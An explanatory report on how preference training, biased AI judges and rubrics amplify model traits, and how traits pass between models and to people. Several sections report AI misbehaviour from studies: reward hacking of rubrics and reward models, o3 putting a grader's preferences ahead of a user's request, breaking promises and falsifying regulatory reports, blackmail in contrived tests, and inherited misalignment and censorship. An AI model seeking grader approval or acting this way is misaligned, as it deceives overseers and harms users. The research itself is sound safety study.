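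More preference data reduced the difference but did not reliably remove it. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, about 100,000 were needed to offset most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A striking gap also remained between a Llama and a Gemma reward model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

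These results compare model families with each other, so they don't show which family is further from what people want. They also rest mainly on one-word answers, which users seldom ask for. A further experiment would have to test whether an assistant trained with a Llama reward model gives more individualistic advice than one trained with a Gemma reward model. If it does, even perfectly balanced comparisons might not prevent it, because part of the advantage was there before the reward model was trained on them.

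### When it comes from an AI judge or its instructions

AI judges have preferences that people don't always share. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. Other tests paired an answer with a padded version nearly three times as long. A fair judge would call each of these pairs a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

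| AI judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the difference is large. The AI judges also differed on length, so a developer who used Llama would reward padding, while one who used Claude would slightly discourage it.

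In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues studied 12 biases in AI judges and reward models. For most of these biases, they took pairs of answers with a known human preference, added an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, to the worse answer, and reduced it in the better one. They then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. Across 18 judges and reward models, this ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically for judging.

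Some of those changes are noise. Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times, but also from wrong to right 291 times. For Prometheus the counts were 1,251 and 352, which leaves little doubt about the bias. Accuracy on unaltered pairs was a poor predictor of how often a model's correct verdicts would flip. Two reward models both judged about 83% of those pairs correctly, yet 11.4% of one's correct verdicts flipped and 23.3% of the other's.

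Length, attractive formatting and position in the pair were the most persistent problems. Soumik, by contrast, found almost no effect of position, but tested it with two identical answers, where a tie is easy to recognise, and used mostly different models.

Developers often give an AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric makes the task more definite, but the judge still has to interpret it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the judge's biases therefore enter the reward directly. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but bias doesn't, so training can raise the average score by making answers longer or more flattering without making them better.

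A rubric can also reward something unintended even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after training on rubric scores. Strong AI judges favoured the trained model when they used the rubric, but favoured the original when they compared the answers as a whole. The rubric had rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the gains came mainly from completeness and from criteria that check whether something is present. Criteria such as "mentions the side effects" are easy to write, but nobody can list everything that an answer should leave out. AI judges gave both verdicts, so people might not agree that the original answers were better.

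A criterion that asked for playful language could have produced the goblin reward in this way. A creature metaphor is an easy way to meet that criterion, and a rubric applied to one answer at a time would not penalise a metaphor for recurring across many answers. OpenAI has not said whether it used a rubric.

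## How training turns a small reward advantage into a habit

A lead of 0.1 points, like the one Juzek and Ward's raters gave to typical AI words, is too small to notice in any single comparison. Training can still turn it into a habit, because the same lead applies to every answer. The strength of the habit depends on the size of the lead, how common the trait was at the start and the optimisation pressure, β.

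### The odds formula

For a single prompt, developers want the policy π with the highest average reward after subtracting the drift penalty. Multiplying that objective by β does not change which policy is best, and it gives:

β · E[ r(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward). It then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities still add up to 1:

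π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

To check that no other policy does better, solve this equation for β · r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes:

log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Now suppose that answers with some trait score d points higher than answers without it, and that the rewards of the two groups are otherwise alike. Every answer with the trait gains an extra factor of exp(βd), so:

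odds after training = odds before training × exp(βd)

The odds are the share of answers with the trait divided by the share without it. A trait in 5% of answers has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. If d is 0.5 and β is 4, the factor is exp(2), or 7.4. The odds rise to 0.39, so the trait appears in 28% of answers. At β = 8, the factor is exp(4), or 54.6, and the trait appears in 74%.

The table applies the formula to the advantages implied by the research on words, jargon and lists. All the traits start at 5% here to make them comparable.

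| Reward advantage | Judges prefer the trait | Rate at β = 4 | Rate at β = 8 | Rate at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (AI words) | 52% | 7% | 10% | 28% |
| 0.18 (jargon) | 54% | 10% | 18% | 66% |
| 0.50 (the example above) | 62% | 28% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.64 (lists) | 65% | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |

When judges prefer a trait only 62% of the time, a mixture of answers would probably suit them best, but strong training pressure produces a policy that shows the trait almost every time. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

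Rare traits grow the most in relative terms. With d = 0.5 and β = 8, a trait in 1 of 10,000 answers rises to about 54 in 10,000, while a trait in 90% of answers can only rise to 99.8%. This is one reason goblin mentions could increase by thousands of percent. OpenAI hasn't published d or β, but if the Nerdy reward caused the whole 40-fold rise under that personality and the formula held exactly, βd must have been at least 3.7, for example an advantage of 0.46 points at β = 8.

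Real training only approximates the formula, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the policy learns only from the rollouts it produces. A trait that occurs in one answer in a million has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 rollouts, in which case no reward can reinforce it directly. If developers use no drift penalty, the ideal policy gives only the highest-scoring answers, and the habit's final rate depends on when they stop. Another round of training with the same reward, starting from the new policy, multiplies the habit's odds again.

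### Traits that rise with the reward

The odds formula assumes that the trait is the only systematic difference between two groups of answers. A more general identity drops that assumption:

d/dβ E[ f(y) ] = Cov( f(y), r(y) )

Here f measures any trait of an answer, such as its word count or whether it mentions a goblin (1 if it does, 0 if not). As β grows, the trait's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to score higher. It is taken over the answers the policy gives at that value of β, since these change during training.

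The identity follows from the formula for π*. A small increase in β changes the log probability of each answer in proportion to its reward minus the current average reward. Answers that score above average become more common, along with their traits.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)d, where p is the trait's current rate and d is the difference in average reward between answers with and without it. With d = 0.5, a trait gains about 2.4 percentage points per unit of β when its rate is 5%, and 12.5 points when its rate is 50%. Growth slows as the rate approaches 100%. A check early in training may therefore show a modest increase just before the trait starts to grow quickly.

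The d in this calculation includes the effect of everything that accompanies the trait. Suppose half of a policy's answers are accurate, accurate answers score one point higher, and metaphors add no reward themselves. If 60% of accurate answers contain a metaphor but only 20% of inaccurate ones do, 40% of all answers contain one before training. At β = 4, about 98% of answers are accurate and 59% contain a metaphor. The metaphor rate can't rise much further, because only 60% of accurate answers contain one. A trait with an advantage of its own can approach 100%.

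The formula works the same way for any trait. Suppose 5% of the answers to a prompt from a user with a foreign name are condescending. If these score half a point higher than the rest, their share rises to 28% at β = 4, as it would for goblins. They might score higher because the judges share the prejudice, or because condescending answers also tend to be more detailed. Training would not filter out harmful quirks in the reward by itself, though the formula gives no reason to think that a reward with one harmless quirk has harmful ones too.

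Preference training can't explain every trait in a finished model. A trait that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however much reward it would have earned. A trait that is statistically independent of the reward keeps its starting rate, so if it is common in the finished model, it was already common in the starting model. Zero covariance between a trait and the reward at one moment is weaker evidence that training left the trait's rate unchanged, because the covariance can change as the mix of answers changes.

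*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to the patterns that produce a model's behaviour, such as motives or rules of thumb. Training selects a pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that leads to its selection, but its final likelihood also depends on how likely it was beforehand. The essay compares this to Bayesian updating, which revises an initial belief in light of evidence. The formula for π* has the same structure, with the starting probability as the initial belief and exp(β × reward) as the evidence.

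The covariance shows how quickly a trait is growing but not which part of training is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses that problem with a method called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, verified the method on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. It is meant to identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause. Apollo Research notes that discussion of why traits spread has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

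### Does the alignment gap always grow?

Gaikwad used the same mathematics to argue that stronger optimisation always widens the alignment gap, Δ, the average amount by which the proxy reward r overrates the true utility U. Putting r − U in place of the trait gives:

dΔ/dβ = Cov( r − U, r )

In the first version of the paper, Gaikwad assumed that this covariance is positive, meaning the answers with the highest rewards tend to be the most overrated. The proof also holds only for values of β up to a limit.

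The assumption is often reasonable. If the reward equals the true utility plus independent random errors, the covariance between reward and error equals the variance of the errors, which is positive. Selecting the highest scores then also favours answers whose scores were inflated by random error.

A mismatch between reward and utility doesn't always widen the gap in Gaikwad's sense, though. Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 0.4 and 0.6 when their true worth is 0.2 and 0.8. Both scores are wrong, but they rank the answers correctly. A policy that starts by giving each answer half the time has a gap of zero, because the errors cancel out. As β grows, the policy moves towards the better answer and the gap falls towards −0.2.

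The gap can't grow without limit either. Both r and U lie between 0 and 1, so their average difference can't exceed 1. Under extreme pressure, the policy gives only the highest-scoring answers. These all have the same reward, so the covariance is zero and the gap stops changing.

The central claim is different in a later version of the paper, where Gaikwad measures the loss in true value compared with the best possible policy and attributes it to a shortage of good feedback. In a share α of situations, one answer is worth 0.5 + γ and the other 0.5 − γ, and the judges slightly favour the worse one. In all other situations, every answer is worth 0.5. There are two possible worlds, which differ in which answer is better. By the theorem, a learner with too few comparisons must lose at least γ/5 on average in one of them.

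As stated, the minimum loss can't be right when difficult situations are rare, which is the case the paper emphasises. A learner could ignore the judges and choose at random, losing γ in the difficult situations and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss would be αγ, where α is the fraction of situations that are difficult. If α is 5%, that is γ/20, a quarter of the supposed minimum. A weaker theorem, with a minimum loss proportional to αγ, may still be true.

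The later version also offers as a remedy a signal that flags situations where judges are unreliable, so that the learner could concentrate its comparisons there. The learner would also need information that the judges tend to choose the wrong answer in those situations, since more comparisons would otherwise make it more certain of that answer.

The original claim about pressure still appears in two places. In a small illustration, the gap grows roughly in proportion to β while β is low. Gaikwad also lists 18 "laws", which he presents as observed regularities, not theorems. They include the claim that the gap goes to infinity as β does, although rewards in the paper's model lie between 0 and 1.

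### When more pressure makes answers worse

Answers can improve even as the gap grows. True utility follows the same identity as any other trait, so it rises with β as long as it covaries positively with the reward. When the errors are random and independent, utility and the gap both grow, so users get better answers while the reward overestimates the improvement by a growing amount.

Utility starts to fall when the highest-scoring answers are no longer the most useful. Suppose a model starts out giving useless answers 90% of the time, useful answers 9.9% of the time and answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model 0.1% of the time. The reward model gives useless answers a score of 0, useful ones 1 and exploits 1.5, even though the exploits are worthless.

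| β | Useless | Useful | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 64% | 35% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

This policy improves greatly under moderate pressure before strong pressure ruins it. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no reason to stop.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy was trained to score higher with one of the smaller models and moved further from its starting point, its score from the large model first rose and then fell. Bigger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

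A habit like mentioning goblins can develop without the over-optimisation that explains some spectacular failures. At β = 4 in the table, most answers are useful and overall quality is far better than before, but exploits are already 60 times as common.

### Models that pursue whatever the grader likes

Besides becoming more or less likely to give particular answers, a capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly and producing it. (The grader is whatever scores the answers, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.) Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

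One example comes from a late stage in the training of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, disregarded the user's request and answered 4.

Such clear cases are unusual, and the researchers picked this one for illustration. Normally the grader rewards what the developers intended, so a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the difference, because a model can act on information about the grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 from different stages of training mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%.

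Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described graders as rewarding one style of programming and users as preferring another. A second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that did not mention these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting what the grader rewards ahead of what users prefer.

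The documents have to cover both the grader and users, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and adopted it, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law.

The researchers chose three style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They created conflicts over these choices between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, and also among those three. They repeated this for four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

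The model's tendency to side with the grader grew between early and late checkpoints across 14 programming evaluations. Its preferences among the other three parties changed less, which suggests that it was not simply becoming more responsive to any authority. The rise was clear on short Python problems and a task about keeping promises, but smaller and sometimes uncertain on moral dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

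The promise task also showed how reward-seeking could affect honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the job without that tool. This time the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the job finished.

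| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader wanted the job finished. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model keep its word almost every time. A similar difference appeared on a second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

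To test the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

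They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the companion article by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), reports that the smaller change fits Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

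These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this run, at least in programming. The researchers examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or remembered more of them because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explanation could adequately account for the rise. But the run was not ordinary preference training, and the checkpoints were not the public version of o3. The experiments don't test whether a chatbot learns to pursue the approval of a reward model that scores its tone or politics.

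A model that sought reward could behave in ways the odds formula doesn't cover. It could produce a trait that had never appeared in its rollouts as soon as it inferred that the grader would like it, and drop the trait when it expected a different grader. A developer might then stop a bias from appearing on one test without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This was one person's course project, so it doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seeking.

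The variety of training tasks might explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reward-seeking with behaviours that earn a high reward without any thought about it. In that model, greater variety favours reward-seeking, and enough variety allows it to dominate by the end of training even when it starts out very unlikely. Nobody has yet tested this by training two copies of a model like Olmo on the same amount of data, one on a narrow set of tasks and the other on a broad one.

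## How habits spread to other settings and later models

The odds formula covers one model answering one kind of prompt. OpenAI's goblins went further, turning up without the Nerdy prompt and again in GPT-5.5. A habit can spread in three ways:

- Training that rewards a trait in one setting can make it more common in others.
- A model's answers can become the examples that its successor imitates.
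- A model can judge or write the next model's training data, so its preferences can carry over even if the new model never imitates its answers.

### From one setting to another

A model uses the same internal numbers for every prompt, so a change that makes goblins more likely under one prompt may also make them more likely under others. How far the change spreads seems to depend partly on what the training answers imply about the model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues followed an earlier experiment and trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, and it became misaligned far beyond programming. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

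The code was the same both times, so the wider change probably came from whether the code implied a programmer who endangers users or a helpful teacher. This was supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that habits learned from a reward would spread in the same way. But reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights, and the goblins' spread beyond the Nerdy prompt is consistent with habits spreading this way.

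### When each generation adds a little

At β = 4, the 0.1-point lead of typical AI words multiplies a trait's odds by 1.49. Suppose a model trained this way writes the examples for its successor, which copies the trait's rate exactly, goes through the same preference training, and then writes the examples for the next model, and so on.

| Generation | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
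| Share of answers with the trait | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 28% |

After five generations, a lead that raters would hardly notice has done as much as a lead of half a point does in one.

The example assumes that the reward favours the trait equally every time, that imitation preserves the trait fully, that all the examples come from the previous model and that nobody intervenes. Small changes to these assumptions can greatly change the result. If imitation cuts the trait's odds by a third at each handover, the loss cancels the gain from the reward and the trait stays at about its original rate. If people write half of the examples and use the trait 5% of the time, the rate after preference training levels off at about 12.5%.

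A trait can also become more common without any reinforcement learning if a model selects the training examples. Suppose a model writes two answers to each prompt, an AI judge keeps one, and the next model is trained to imitate the kept answers. If the judge picks the answer with the trait 60% of the time when only one has it, a trait found in 5% of answers rises to 6% after one round and 12% after five. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that repeatedly retraining on selected outputs maximises the reward behind the selection. A developer who uses only SFT may therefore still be doing preference training in effect.

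### Whether traits grow in practice

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether traits compound over repeated rounds of training in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. They trained a model on examples of a trait, had it answer new prompts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the cycle.

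With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles but did not grow. Other traits mostly persisted or faded. Some grew, but the growth was fragile. In one run that started from 24 examples of superstitious optimism, the trait rose almost to the maximum score, but by then the answers were mostly strings of lucky emojis. With 26 examples, the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

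Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO and always labelled the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. When they started each cycle from the previous cycle's model, superstitious optimism and bliss reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, while the answers mostly stayed coherent. When they started each cycle from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

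So imitation alone tends to preserve a trait or lose it, and the trait grows only if training favours it every time. The DPO experiment shows what would happen if users always preferred the newer model's style, but the researchers assumed that preference and didn't test for it. The experiment also doesn't quite match the example of 1.49 per generation, in which each model first imitates its predecessor and then goes through its own preference training. The models were small by commercial standards, and the researchers measured each trait with only 12 questions.

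In real model families, too, resemblance to an earlier model can persist without growing steadily. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and twelve models that developers had built from those two, and found R1's signature in all fourteen. On one set of questions, seven of the twelve descendants showed the signature more strongly than their parent, but on another set only three did. The signature is a measure of general resemblance to R1, and a particular habit could follow a different pattern.

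### What Gemini learned from its examples

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) examines which stage of training a model's behaviour comes from. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only SFT, using Gemini's own training examples. They compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

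The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 prompts from real users. The models with only SFT scored about the same as the released ones. The researchers concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and SFT, which surprised them.

Google DeepMind does not extend this conclusion to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. One reader objected that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning might be weak, in which case a company that did it better would get a different result. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining and how much from SFT, which the comparison can't separate. Many of the behaviours that the automatic raters flagged on the users' prompts were probably false alarms, which could hide a real difference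 between the models.

The tests also concerned safety, so they don't reveal whether later training changed Gemini's tone, its favourite words or its readiness to agree.

### Replacing answers and deleting them

If SFT examples carry a bad trait, the obvious fix is to delete the examples that show it. A second report from June 2026 investigates why this often works badly. Google DeepMind studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

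- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- **Date confusion:** when asked to summarise documents from 2026, it doubts that the year is really 2026.
- **Blackmail:** it resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, which does not have these traits. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts in separate runs, each with answers from a different source. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original Olmo answers, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Results with answers from two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, were consistent with this. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the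 teacher model's answers.

Negative emotion behaved differently. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and changing the teacher model then made little difference.

The researchers next looked for the answers responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer from Gemini or Olmo that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The researchers changed the answers to the date prompts and tested for date confusion, then changed the answers to the role-play prompts and tested for blackmail. Both experiments showed the same pattern.

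| Answers to the small subset | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Trait appears |
| Deleted | Olmo | Trait stays low |
| Olmo | Gemini | Trait largely disappears |
| Deleted | Gemini | Trait remains |

Replacing 5–7% of the answers could introduce the trait or remove it, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A model trained without answers about dates still has to respond to questions about them, and it seems to extrapolate from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas Olmo's answers give it different examples to learn from.

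Blackmail was also easier to introduce than date confusion. It rose when the researchers used Gemini's answers on 89 safety prompts that one or both models had refused, which made up less than 1% of the data. They think role-play is the underlying trait, so a student that learns to play along with fictional scenarios also plays along with the blackmail scenario.

Google DeepMind had listed several explanations for why filtering fails, and the results weaken some of them.

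| Explanation | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no SFT data could remove it | Weakened: Olmo's answers removed date confusion and blackmail |
| The prompts cause the trait, or cover the situation so poorly that the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts whatever it read about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits behaved differently |
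| Subliminal learning: the answers carry the trait in patterns unrelated to their meaning | Weakened: teacher and student had different starting models |
| Mild signs of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
| The remaining answers suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait | Still possible |

The last two explanations are hard to tell apart. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. This would happen if each answer added a little evidence about the assistant's character, but also if many answers contained faint traces of the trait.

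These results are preliminary. In the blackmail test, Olmo itself may refrain only because it fails to notice the opportunity. Training on Olmo's answers also made Gemini slightly less likely to notice it, but in the runs where Gemini did notice, the blackmail score was still the lowest of all.

### Inherited censorship in open models

A follow-up with open models reproduced much of this with teachers and students from different companies. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that often becomes despondent under criticism, answered 20,000 prompts, and a filter deleted every exchange with a hint of negative emotion. A Qwen model trained on the rest still became more despondent than one trained on Llama's answers, though much less so than Gemma. Deleting all answers that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but did not change how despondent it became. This is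 further evidence against the idea that students recognise their teacher and adopt its reputation.

In the blackmail scenario, training on a newer Gemma model's answers raised the blackmail rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 9%. The habit did not always transfer, since a smaller Qwen model trained on the same Gemma answers hardly ever blackmailed anyone.

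The censorship experiment comes closest to the biases that worry critics. Its teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denies well-documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre and the Uyghurs. On 90 questions about such subjects, it denied about 44% of the facts. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. It denied about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to general prompts, from which a filter had removed everything sensitive about China.

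The filter had almost nothing to remove, because only 4 of the 20,000 exchanges touched on China. Adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's answers raised the rate to 48%, while adding them with a more honest model's answers lowered it to about 5%. The denials may have come from Qwen's answers on politics in general, which a filter for China would not catch. A developer who searched the training data for Chinese propaganda would have found almost none and still have trained a model that repeats it.

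### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can pass on a trait through training data that has no meaningful connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and basic punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

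Harmful traits spread in the same way. The GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code generated number sequences, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the filtered sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

The effect generally requires teacher and student to start from the same model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably change Qwen2.5-7B, nor did training on Qwen2.5-7B's numbers reliably change GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same model, did influence each other.

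A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Call the shared starting parameters θ₀. The teacher takes a small training step εv, where v is a direction that makes owls more likely. Its output for any input x, even a list of numbers, then changes by about ε · J(x)v, where J(x) describes how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's output moves in the direction J(x)ᵀ · εJ(x)v. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is:

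v · J(x)ᵀ · εJ(x)v = ε ‖J(x)v‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the overlap is exactly zero, the student moves partly along v, and its preference for owls increases slightly even though it was trained only on numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond differently to parameter changes, and the guarantee no longer holds. It then mostly imitates the teacher's original behaviour rather than the new trait.

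The theorem covers one tiny training step with access to the teacher's full output probabilities, so it does not guarantee a visible effect after ordinary training on filtered text. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the network, but disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%.

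The effect also does not build up over generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued the owl experiment for ten generations, also with LoRA. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its student did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The researchers had picked two of their three lineages because more of the teacher's number sequences passed the filter, so these figures may not be typical.

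Subliminal learning is a poor explanation for the Gemini results because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting models. Cloud and colleagues allow for transfer between different models if one has first learned to imitate the other closely, so this argument would be weaker if Flash had earlier learned from a related Gemini. That objection hardly applies to the open-model experiments, where traits passed from Gemma to Qwen and from Qwen to Llama. Those students were probably learning from aspects of the answers' meaning or style that the filters missed. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), the researchers' earlier summary, warned that filtering might be unable to stop subliminal transfer even in principle. The Gemini results give a more ordinary reason to distrust filters, which is that they may miss traits expressed in the meaning or style of the answers.

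### The loop through people

People also read what models write. If they pick up a model's habits, they may pass those habits on through text used to train later models and through their judgements of which answers are better.

The best evidence that people pick up words from ChatGPT comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended with data up to April 2026. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only episodes that sounded unscripted to exclude speakers reading out ChatGPT's text. They estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, using a mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before its release.

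In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. "Delve" later fell below its expected level, around the time it became notorious as a sign of AI writing and newer models stopped favouring it. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed above their expected levels.

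Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed a pattern. Random assignment makes this good evidence of a short-term effect, but the experiment lasted a single session.

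Other studies are consistent with some influence, though less conclusive:

- Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common, but only five rises were statistically significant, and "delve" was not among them. They had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT.
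- *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in eight.
- Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on a network of question-and-answer sites. Words that models overuse rose about 14% above their earlier trend. The rise was about 29% on the sites where users edited answers least, and absent where they edited most.
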